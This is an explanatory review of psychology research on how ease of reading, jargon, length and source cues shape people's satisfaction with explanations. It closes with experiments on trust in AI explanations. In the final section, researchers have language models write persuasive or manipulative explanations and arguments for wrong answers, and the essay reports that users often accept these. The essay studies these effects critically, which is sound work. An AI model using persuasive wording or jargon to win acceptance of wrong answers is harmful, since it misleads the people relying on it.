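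Both kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems as smoothly as possible while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried to solve each problem in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solution as in the lecture. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials.

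Students' feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes than after the lectures, but their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. The pattern held for both topics. Each student experienced both methods, so differences between students cannot explain it.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to fluency. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures. Students who agreed more strongly that the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. Further interviews suggested that students mainly used "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth.

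That analysis is inconclusive because someone who feels they have learned a lot is likely to call the instructor effective for that reason, so the two questions may partly measure the same thing. The active classes may also have shown students more of what they didn't know, since a student who fails to solve a problem discovers a gap that they might have missed by watching the instructor solve it. Lower ratings after the active classes could therefore reflect an accurate sense of what students still had to learn, together with a failure to notice how much the attempt had taught them.

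Later studies of felt learning have had mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. This matches the Harvard result, but it is only an association between the type of class and students' answers.

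*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial in which medical students tried both methods, found the opposite. The students preferred the active sessions on all four questions, including how much they felt they had learned. They were older than the Harvard students and had completed a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their progress. The sessions also covered different material.

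*Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions* reports another exception. In a flipped class, students study the material beforehand and work on it together during class. Students in the flipped and lecture sections did equally well in exams, but those in the flipped section felt they had learned more. Some in the lecture section thought they were getting a worse education and lower marks, even though they could look up everyone's anonymised scores. Lectures are supposed to feel easier, so this belief seems to have come from ideas about which method is better.

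Taken together, these studies do not support the claim that students always mistake a smooth lecture for a better one.

### Simplified science articles

Lecture experiments measure people's confidence that they can remember something. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues instead studied laypeople's confidence that they can judge a scientific claim for themselves. In an experiment published in 2017, laypeople read real science articles, some written for the public and others for experts. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of them.

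Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect of science popularization. They worry that a simple account makes readers forget how much they depend on experts. For example, a short article about a treatment may leave out disagreements between studies and the reasons for preferring one method to another. A reader can understand every sentence and still not know enough to decide whether the treatment works. Simplified summaries by AI systems raise the same concern.

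This evidence is more relevant to explanations than the judgements about cities in Chile are, but it isolates ease less well because popular and expert articles differ in content as well as difficulty. A popular article might persuade people because it gives a clearer reason or mentions fewer doubts. Some of the added confidence may also be justified, since a reader who understands an argument can judge it better. To show that the confidence is misplaced, researchers would need to test whether easier articles make people worse at telling sound claims from unsound ones.

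### Hard-to-read fonts

If easy reading leads people to accept claims too quickly, difficult reading might make them think more carefully. Adam Alter and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 40 students, who solved three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90 per cent got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those who read them in a small, faint font.

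The experiment had only about 20 students in each group, too few to estimate such an effect reliably. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined its results with those of 16 attempts to replicate it. People took slightly longer to answer when the font was hard to read, but the font made no difference to how many puzzles they solved. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit when they looked at people of different ability and at different settings.

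Some researchers also hoped that hard-to-read fonts would help students remember what they read. After an encouraging report in 2011, dozens of experiments tested this with different texts and participants, with mixed results. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on how doctors judge their own knowledge, lists several papers on each side of the wider dispute over whether difficulty makes people think more analytically.

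Some kinds of difficulty do improve memory. Undorf describes experiments in which people remembered words better after seeing them in fragments or only briefly than after seeing them whole and clearly. In one experiment, people expected the reverse. Reconstructing a word requires more work than reading it in an ugly font, which may be why it helps more consistently.

Deslauriers and colleagues cite the research on fonts to support the idea that struggling with material deepens learning. Their own result does not depend on that research, because trying to solve a physics problem, unlike squinting at faint print, gives students practice in the skill that the test measures.

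The failure of the font experiments does little to weaken the evidence on judged truth. Reber and Schwarz tested whether easy reading makes people more likely to accept a claim, while Alter and colleagues tested whether difficult reading makes them reason better. Faint print could make a reader slightly more doubtful of a claim without making them any better at working out whether it is true.

### When is ease a reasonable cue?

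Ease is useful evidence of truth if true claims are easier to take in than false ones. How useful it is depends on the size of the difference:

odds that an easy claim is true = odds before noticing the ease × (share of true claims that feel easy / share of false claims that feel easy)

Suppose that half of the claims someone meets are true, and that 60 per cent of the true ones feel easy to read, compared with 40 per cent of the false ones. The odds that an easy claim is true are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. If equal shares of true and false claims feel easy, the odds are even, and ease should make no difference to whether a claim is judged true. Reber and Schwarz created that situation by choosing the colours of their statements without regard to truth, and researchers do much the same when they choose which statements to repeat.

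Outside the laboratory, the fraction may well be above 1. Many people repeat the same correct version of a fact, while errors about it can take many forms, so a familiar claim is somewhat more likely to be true. A writer who understands the subject can also produce both clear prose and sound content, whereas a confused writer may use jargon and needlessly long words to hide the confusion.

Ease can also be a fair guide to learning. Carpenter and colleagues cite research in which making a text less coherent lowered both how well people expected to remember it and how well they did remember it. In their own three experiments, students could judge to some extent, though not precisely, how well they had followed a lecture. Those who predicted higher scores tended to get them, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.44 that were similar for fluent and halting lectures.

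Ease is a less useful cue when someone can produce it without the knowledge that usually accompanies it. An actor can rehearse a lecture on a subject he does not understand, and an advertiser can pay to have a false claim repeated. When an author leaves out a difficult step, a reader new to the subject has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Experiments that separate ease of reading from truth can show that people rely on ease when it is uninformative, but they cannot show how often this misleads people in ordinary life. To find out, researchers would need to collect explanations that people read in ordinary life, have experts check their accuracy, and ask other readers how easy they were to read.

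## Why would readers prefer an explanation they find harder to follow?

In most experiments, readers don't prefer the harder explanation. Long words and jargon usually lower people's ratings of a text, as we would expect if ease of reading raises them. The main exception is that when an explanation leaves out the step between cause and effect, people find it more satisfying if it contains jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the missing step and assume that the unfamiliar term supplies it.

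### Needlessly long words

Many writers seem to think that difficult words impress readers. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86.4 per cent said they had. He then ran five experiments with Stanford students to test whether this works.

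In the first experiment, students read an extract from an application for graduate study in English and decided whether to admit the applicant. Oppenheimer made some of these extracts harder to read by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. He scored each decision from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). In the other experiments, students rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

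| Experiment | Students | What made the harder version harder | Rating of easier version | Rating of harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | Longest synonyms | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 2, author named as Descartes | 39 in both halves | A more complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 2, author not named | As above | The same translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 85 | Long words in a sociology abstract | 4.80 | 4.26 |
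| 4 | 51 | A hard-to-read font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 27 | Faint, streaky print | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Students in the first experiment may have been reacting to clumsy writing, since a thesaurus often supplies words that don't quite fit. In the third experiment, Oppenheimer therefore replaced the long words in a real abstract with shorter ones. If replacing words were the problem, the simplified version should have done worse than the original, but it did better.

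The results of the first four experiments are statistically weak. Oppenheimer reports a significant difference between versions in the first, but his test statistic (F = 2.46) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The p-values in the second and third are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fourth result is significant only in a one-tailed test. All four results point in the same direction, so long words probably do some harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

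In the fifth experiment, Oppenheimer printed some copies of the text when the department's printer was low on toner. Students who read the faint copies rated the author as more intelligent than the other students did. He suggests that they could see why the text was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author and overcorrected. This fits the idea that people stop relying on a feeling of difficulty once they notice that it has an irrelevant cause, but the experiment had only 27 students, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

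These students were judging authors, and the long words added no technical content. The experiments suggest that difficulty alone does not impress readers. If jargon makes an explanation more satisfying, it probably does so despite making the explanation harder to read.

### Jargon in descriptions of new technology

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 Americans three paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten jargon terms in each paragraph, and the rest read plain versions of the same length.

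Participants rated the jargon versions at 4.57 out of 7 for ease of reading and the plain ones at 5.27, a large difference (d of about 0.7). But one of the statements on the scale was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", which is almost a direct question about jargon, so part of the difference may reflect only that the terms were unfamiliar.

People who found the paragraphs harder to read also resisted the message more, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues estimate that jargon, by making the paragraphs harder to read, raised perceived risk by 0.11 points and lowered support by 0.08 points on seven-point scales. These effects are small, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot be sure which reactions caused which.

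Half of the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this did not make the text feel any easier. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, said in an interview for Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020) that these participants chose not to look up the definitions. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about readers who do see a definition.

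Shulman and colleagues also reported, in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, that people who read jargon were less interested in science afterwards and felt less well informed about it. These were the same participants as in the first paper, according to a university press release (Grabmeier, 2020, *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

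In an example from the press release, one version said that a surgical robot works through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", and the other said that its programming makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky. The plain sentence already explains how the robot helps, so there was nothing obvious missing for the jargon to supply. The researchers also did not ask how satisfying the paragraphs were as explanations.

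### When does jargon make an explanation more satisfying?

Across three experiments, each with more than 700 people, Cruz and Lombrozo varied the quality of the explanation and how they introduced the jargon. One experiment used circular explanations, one used minimal explanations that gave part of a mechanism, and one used complete explanations that gave every main step.

One topic was why hard sweets give off light when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." In one jargon version, the researchers kept the plain words and added that "charged leptons" collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. In the other, they replaced the plain words with these terms, so the length stayed about the same. The complete explanation was that crushing the sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that can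 be absorbed and given off again as visible light.

The other two topics were the crystals known as wine diamonds and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer. Each participant read about all three topics, one in plain words, one with added jargon and one with jargon in place of plain words. The table shows how much the jargon changed the ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Explanation | How the researchers introduced jargon | Satisfaction | Comprehensibility |
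|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Added to plain words | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular | Replaced plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | Added to plain words | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.60 |
| Minimal | Replaced plain words | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | Added to plain words | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete | Replaced plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

In just one of the six comparisons, people were clearly more satisfied with a version they found harder to follow. In that version, jargon replaced the plain words of a circular explanation. When the researchers instead added jargon to a circular explanation, satisfaction rose further but comprehensibility did not clearly fall, perhaps because readers still had the plain words.

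Some of the gain from added jargon may be due to length. The circular explanations with added jargon had 20 to 22 words, compared with 10 to 15 for the plain ones. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues found that length raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did. But length cannot explain the 0.40-point gain when jargon replaced plain words.

Jargon raised the average satisfaction rating of circular explanations from 2.81 to 3.49, but this was still below the ratings for plain minimal explanations (3.91) and plain complete ones (4.40). Different people rated the three kinds of explanation, so these comparisons are approximate.

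The harm Bullock and colleagues found fits this pattern, because they replaced plain words with jargon in paragraphs that already described how a technology works.

### Do readers assume that jargon fills a gap?

Someone who reads that burning scented candles leads to cancer by changing how bladder cells replicate may wonder what the change is. If the text adds that the candles change "base excision repair", the reader may assume that this is the missing step. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying because it reduces the sense that a step is missing between cause and effect.

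They tested this with 1,014 people and five topics. Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones, and each person saw one explanation with added jargon and one without. Participants rated their satisfaction and said to what extent the explanation had gaps, which the researchers defined as missing information that a complete explanation would need.

Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points but had no detectable effect on satisfaction with complete ones. It also made people see somewhat fewer gaps in complete explanations, and this reduction was 0.47 points larger for circular ones. For complete explanations, the harder reading may have cancelled out the benefit of seeing fewer gaps.

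The technical terms may have filled a real gap for some readers. Someone who knows what leptons are would learn from the circular explanation that charged particles play a part in the light. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore repeated the experiment with 509 people, replacing the real terms with invented ones made by rearranging their letters ("acidogenesis" became "egenacidosis"). Circular explanations with these terms still seemed more satisfying and less incomplete.

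In a further experiment with 1,012 people, the researchers removed the remaining clues to the meaning of the jargon. For example, they replaced "base excision repair" with the single word "bensatonicity", so that readers could not learn anything from the word "repair". The explanations appeared as social media posts, and each person rated just one. Participants first saw two posts on other topics, one with jargon and one without, for comparison.

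Satisfaction rose by 0.80 points with real terms, about 0.42 with rearranged ones and about 0.29 in the social media posts. The last two figures are sums of effects that the researchers report separately. Readers may have recognised some of the real terms or learned something from them, which would explain part of the difference. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, the posts with and without jargon were about equally long, which removed any benefit from length. The smallest gain is therefore probably the best estimate of how much an empty term adds by itself, at least for these topics.

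### What mediation analysis can and cannot show

Cruz and Lombrozo used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on satisfaction went through perceived gaps. The calculation has two steps. In the social media experiment, jargon lowered ratings of how many gaps there were by 0.44 points. Among people who saw the same kind of post, each extra point on the gap scale went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives the effect through perceived gaps:

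effect through perceived gaps = (−0.44) × (−0.65) = 0.29 points

The remaining direct effect of jargon was about zero (95 per cent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.17). Researchers call this full mediation, although the interval still allows for a modest effect by another route. With real terms, an estimated 0.48 points of the effect came through perceived gaps and 0.37 did not, so gaps accounted for a little over half.

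The researchers randomly chose which explanations contained jargon, so they can conclude that jargon caused people to see fewer gaps and feel more satisfied. But they did not randomly assign how many gaps people saw, so the link between seeing fewer gaps and feeling more satisfied is only a correlation. Someone who already liked an explanation might have reported fewer gaps for that reason. Another reaction, such as finding the explanation more believable, might also have affected both ratings.

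For some of the topics, another plausible reason is that jargon makes readers believe the claim being explained. The question about scented candles assumes that they cause bladder cancer, which many readers may not have heard before. If jargon persuades them that the link is real, they may be more satisfied with the explanation and less inclined to look for gaps in it.

The two ratings may also partly measure the same thing. Calling an explanation incomplete is already a criticism, so we would expect the ratings to correlate even if jargon worked in some other way. In later experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo tried a better test, which was to make people notice the gaps and see whether their satisfaction fell.

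Another limit is the small number of topics. The first three experiments used three topics, and the next three used those plus two more. Except in the social media experiment, the statistical models allowed ratings to differ between topics but used a single jargon effect for all of them. The confidence intervals therefore give little indication of how much the effect would vary with new topics. Such variation would not be surprising, since in the 2015 study by Weisberg and colleagues, neuroscience clearly raised ratings for only two of four phenomena.

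### Other reasons jargon might satisfy readers

Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations. Readers might respond to this apparent expertise whether or not they notice a gap in the explanation. But jargon raised satisfaction only for circular explanations, so Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that expertise could not explain the effect.

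This argument shows that perceived expertise is not the whole explanation, but it may still contribute. Jargon increased perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. With complete explanations, the added difficulty may also have offset any benefit from greater trust in the source. To separate the two accounts, researchers could tell participants that the same expert wrote every explanation. If jargon still made the circular ones more satisfying, the effect would not be due to a change in how readers saw the source.

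The idea that readers admire science in general has the same problem, because that admiration should make jargon appealing in complete explanations too. The reductive hypothesis, that people prefer explanations from a more basic science, fits some of the real terms, such as "charged leptons". It fits invented terms such as "bensatonicity" less well, because they don't belong to any science, although readers may have assumed that they did.

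The perceived-gap account does not fit some of the neuroscience experiments well. If irrelevant neuroscience worked by filling gaps, it should have helped circular explanations more than good ones, but Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that it helped both equally. Their good explanations may also have had gaps, but so did Cruz and Lombrozo's minimal explanations, and jargon did not make those more satisfying. Neuroscience and jargon may therefore work partly for different reasons. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues also found that plain references to the brain raised ratings as much as technical ones did.

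A name may make an explanation more satisfying even when it refers only to the thing that needs explaining. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, told people that someone behaved oddly because of a tendency to behave that way. People found this circular explanation better when the tendency had a name, such as the name of an unfamiliar disorder. Giffin and colleagues suggest that a named category leads people to infer an underlying cause.

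This account resembles the perceived-gap account, because in both readers infer something that isn't in the text, but the two differ in what the word has to name. If any label suggests a cause, calling the light from crushed sweets "bensatonicity" should make the explanation seem better. If readers need something to fill a gap, the word should help more when it names a process between the crushing and the light. Cruz and Lombrozo did not compare these two uses of the word.

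Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, found that people rated explanations lower when their labels were not in common use, even when the label only named what needed explaining. Invented jargon may have avoided these lower ratings because readers assumed that scientists used the terms.

### Obscure texts and trusted authors

Whether readers admire obscure writing may also depend on who wrote it. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) argues that people often judge an intellectual guru's words profound because they have failed to grasp them. Readers trust the author, so they assume a difficult passage has a meaning worth finding. Sperber suggests that this trust can grow out of control when many people share it, since each reader's praise gives others more reason to trust the author.

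The guru effect cannot explain why people were more satisfied with jargon in posts from unfamiliar accounts. Oppenheimer's experiment with Descartes is also a small test of the effect. A difficult translation lowered students' ratings of the author's intelligence by about as much when they knew he was Descartes as when they did not know the author. The students had studied Descartes and thought him highly intelligent, so the difficult translation should have impressed them if they were treating him as a guru. But there were only 39 students, who read one paragraph each and were not asked whether it was profound.

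Psychologists have studied a related reaction to pseudo-profound statements, which are grammatical sentences made of impressive words but without a clear meaning. In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people often rated such statements as at least somewhat profound. Unlike circular explanations with jargon, these statements use mostly familiar words and don't claim to explain anything, so readers have no missing step between cause and effect to fill in.

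The source also affects how people judge these statements. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues presented computer-generated statements of this kind as the words of either a scientist or a spiritual guru. ScienceAlert reports that the study had 10,195 participants from 24 countries. According to PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist* (2022), people generally found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist. This shows that people rely on the source when they can't judge the content. Showing that they value obscurity would require comparing these statements with clear ones from the same sources.

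### Is it a mistake to be more satisfied?

Relying on other people's knowledge is often reasonable. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that people accept their doctor's word that antibiotics can help cure pneumonia, without understanding how. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that an unfamiliar term can also be a placeholder for knowledge that other people have. Someone who reads about "base excision repair" may not know what it is, but can reasonably infer that biologists have named and studied a process.

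A technical term suggests to readers that the phenomenon has an underlying cause and belongs to a field of research, and it gives them something to look up. If scientists who know a mechanism are more likely to name it than people who don't, the term is also some evidence that the writer knows more than the explanation includes. Cruz and Lombrozo invented their terms, which removed the connection between using a term and knowing the mechanism, but participants had no reason to suspect that the terms were invented.

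Jargon may also remind readers that they need an expert. In the first three experiments, people who had read jargon were more likely to say they wanted expert advice before deciding whether the explanation was true. An earlier conference abstract on the same experiments, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, lists this effect as detrimental, while the 2025 paper calls it arguably beneficial. The later view seems more reasonable, since a layperson usually can't tell from one sentence whether scented candles cause cancer.

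Scharrer and colleagues' work on the easiness effect suggests that plain writing has the opposite risk. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, add that avoiding jargon may make the author seem less expert, so a knowledgeable writer who explains something simply could lose some of the trust they deserve.

It is less clear that jargon makes people seek help in practice, because Cruz and Lombrozo asked people only what they would like to do. In the experiment by Bullock and colleagues, readers only had to move the mouse to see what a term meant, and according to Shulman they chose not to. They had no particular reason to care what the terms meant, though, and someone making a medical decision might behave differently.

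The placeholder account also does not justify everything people reported. A reader who treats a term as standing for other people's knowledge should not feel that they have gained that knowledge themselves. Yet adding jargon to circular explanations made people feel they had learned more, and in a later experiment it also made them expect to explain the phenomenon better themselves. They may have learned that a term exists, but they could not have learned from an invented term why sweets give off light.

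## Do the same cues work when the explanation comes from an AI system?

People agree with an AI system's answer more often when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. Longer explanations also make them more confident that the answer is right. But none of the experiments below added irrelevant technical detail to an AI system's answer, so they cannot show whether the seductive allure effect also occurs with AI explanations.

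Two of the experiments with AI systems mainly measure whether people accept or reject the system's answer after reading an explanation. Experiments on neuroscience and jargon rarely recorded such decisions. Researchers call the tendency to accept the system's answer reliance. Reliance helps people when the system is right and harms them when it is wrong, so an ideal explanation would increase reliance only when the system is right. The other experiments with AI systems mainly use ratings, such as how much people trust an answer.

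### Reasons without content

In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When the person claimed to be in a rush, 94 per cent agreed, and 93 per cent agreed when the person gave the circular reason "because I have to make copies".

The empty reason made no difference when the request was larger. With 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, compared with 42 per cent of those who heard that the person was in a rush. The groups were also small, so the difference between 60 and 93 per cent is between 9 and 14 people out of 15.

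Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea in 2019 with a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanation for the recommendations, another saw an explanation that contained no information, and a third saw a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But the experiment had only 30 participants across the three groups, so it could easily have missed a considerable difference in trust.

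### Explanations of right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger, preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta's answers came either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both. Half of the answers were wrong.

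| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rated justification of right answers (out of 7) | Rated justification of wrong answers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When there were no sources, participants thought the explanations justified wrong answers as well as right ones. Explanations also made people less curious. When a right answer came alone, 71 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with only 28 per cent when it came with an explanation. The drop was similar for wrong answers. Rhodes and colleagues had raised a similar worry about irrelevant neuroscience in their study of news articles.

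Whether greater reliance makes people less accurate depends on how often the system is right:

change in accuracy = (share of right answers × rise in agreement with them) − (share of wrong answers × rise in agreement with them)

Explanations raised agreement by 11.0 percentage points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. Because Theta was right half the time, explanations raised participants' accuracy by about 3 points overall. Sources raised it by about 8 points, because they lowered agreement with wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Theta was much less accurate than the best systems. If it had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would have raised accuracy by about 9 points and sources by about 7. Explanations can therefore lead people to accept more wrong answers and still raise their overall accuracy.

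The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible from the start, and agreement with it had less room to rise. The rise of 11.0 points therefore may not mean that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also did not report a significant difference between the two gains.

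The comparison also differs from the one in the neuroscience experiments because Theta's explanations contained facts about the subject. Someone who agreed with an answer because of those facts was responding to content, even if some of it was false. Each participant also saw answers with and without explanations, which may have made the ones without look worse. In their comments, 28 people said they had rejected an answer because it had no explanation.

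### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources can also act as a cue. Adding links to a correct answer without changing its wording raised its justification rating from 2.58 to 4.45, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. One participant called missing links "a red flag".

Unlike explanations, sources were useful partly because people could check them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but did not open any. Participants chose whether to open the links, so some of this difference may exist because those who did were more careful or already doubted the answer. The links also led to real, mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or broken links could make a response look more trustworthy without helping anyone.

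Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. In the item about Brazil, Theta answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent with the answer.

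Readers therefore noticed at least some of what the explanations said, although most still accepted the answer. The estimate comes from only three questions, and the contradictions arose by accident when the researchers generated the text, so people may have rejected those three answers more often for other reasons.

### Longer explanations

People rate longer explanations of behaviour more highly (Weisberg and colleagues, 2015), and AI systems can easily produce extra length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether length also makes people believe an AI system's answer. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from three language models, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Many of the questions were hard without specialist knowledge, so participants had to rely mainly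 on the explanation.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the added length did not make the answers more accurate. They also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

The overestimate is harder to interpret than the effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the models' confidence, measured by the probability a model assigned to its answer, ranged evenly from low to high. The models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of these questions correctly. Participants who expected a typical mixture of questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy whatever explanations they read. This problem does not affect the comparison between short and long explanations.

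Length wasn't a useful sign of how much a model knew in this experiment, because the researchers had instructed the models to write at three different lengths. Readers could still have had a reason to trust the longer explanations, since a model that knows little about a subject might have less to say about it.

### Persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that the most persuasive explanations did not have the largest effect, which suggests that people don't simply give in to confident wording. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class, based on facts about that person. Each time, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, also gave a prediction. One group saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also read an explanation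 in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations were similar in length and reading level.

The researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more, and become less accurate, as the language became more persuasive. Instead, the neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in reliance compared with the prediction alone. The rise was only marginally significant for the persuasive wording and not significant for the extreme wording, which included exaggerated and manipulative language. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the extreme wording unconvincing. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover that predictions explained in strong language were no more likely to be correct.

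Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time, so people who followed it more often should usually have done better. By the formula above, this benefit would disappear only if agreement with wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as agreement with right ones. An unplanned analysis suggests that much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

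The experiment could also have missed a small change in accuracy. With 80 people in each group, it would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. It provides no evidence that explanations improved people's decisions, but it does not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments written by a language model can affect people's judgement even on matters of common sense. They took 100 questions from two standard collections, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private (the right answer is "bedroom"). For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both the right answer and one wrong answer.

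Participants rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives averages for the two collections together.

| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Against the answer | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Both | 3.5 | 2.3 |

An argument in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when people read an argument that an obvious answer was "plausible", they took it to mean that the answer was only plausible. There may be a simpler reason, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants. If the new participants used the middle of the scale more, ratings would rise for wrong answers and fall for right ones regardless of the arguments.

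Comparing ratings of answers shown with arguments for and against them avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings come from the new study. Wrong answers scored about 0.9 points higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them, so the arguments clearly affected ratings. But people still rated right answers about a point higher than wrong ones when each came with an argument in its favour.

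It is also unclear how much of the effect is a mistake. An argument for an unlikely answer usually describes circumstances in which it would be true. For example, a dropped glass might bounce if it landed on a trampoline. Someone who had not thought of that could reasonably raise their rating a little. An argument's length had almost no relation to how much ratings changed, so reading more text does not explain the effect.

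In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) reported that people trust wrong answers almost as much as right ones when a model explains them well. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam questions with an answer and an explanation from a language model, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. On about 65 per cent of trials, participants chose the explanation as the main reason for their rating. On these trials, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones.

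This comparison leaves out many of the trials on which people noticed an error. A participant who knew that an answer was wrong would probably name their own knowledge, not the explanation, as the reason for their low trust. On the trials where people relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. If we combine both kinds of trial, which make up more than 80 per cent of the data, the averages are about 4.5 and 4.9, a difference of 0.4 points instead of 0.06. That is still small, but it shows that people could tell right from wrong answers to some extent.

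Every answer in the experiment also came with an explanation, so there is no way to tell how much trust the explanations added. Fan and colleagues had already removed the explanations that scored lowest for trustworthiness, which would make the remaining ones more persuasive than a typical sample. Trust in wrong answers remained strongest on hard questions and among people who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI.

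In both of these studies, the researchers chose the answer and instructed the model to defend it, so the results show that a model can make a convincing case for an error someone has assigned to it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond what these designs support when it cites both studies as evidence that people find language models' "self-explanations", or explanations of their own decisions, persuasive even when the model is wrong. When a model makes its own mistakes, its explanations might be weaker, perhaps because they contain contradictions or signs of uncertainty. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues are better evidence on this point because the models explained answers they had chosen themselves.

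### Equations, citations and jargon

Fan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of technical detail. Some of their explanations cited research or statistics, some contained an equation or a proof, and some had none of these. In nearly every subject, people trusted answers more when the explanation cited research or statistics. They also trusted answers more when the tone was neutral than when it was flattering or sympathetic, which suggests that people respond more to signs of expertise than to friendliness.

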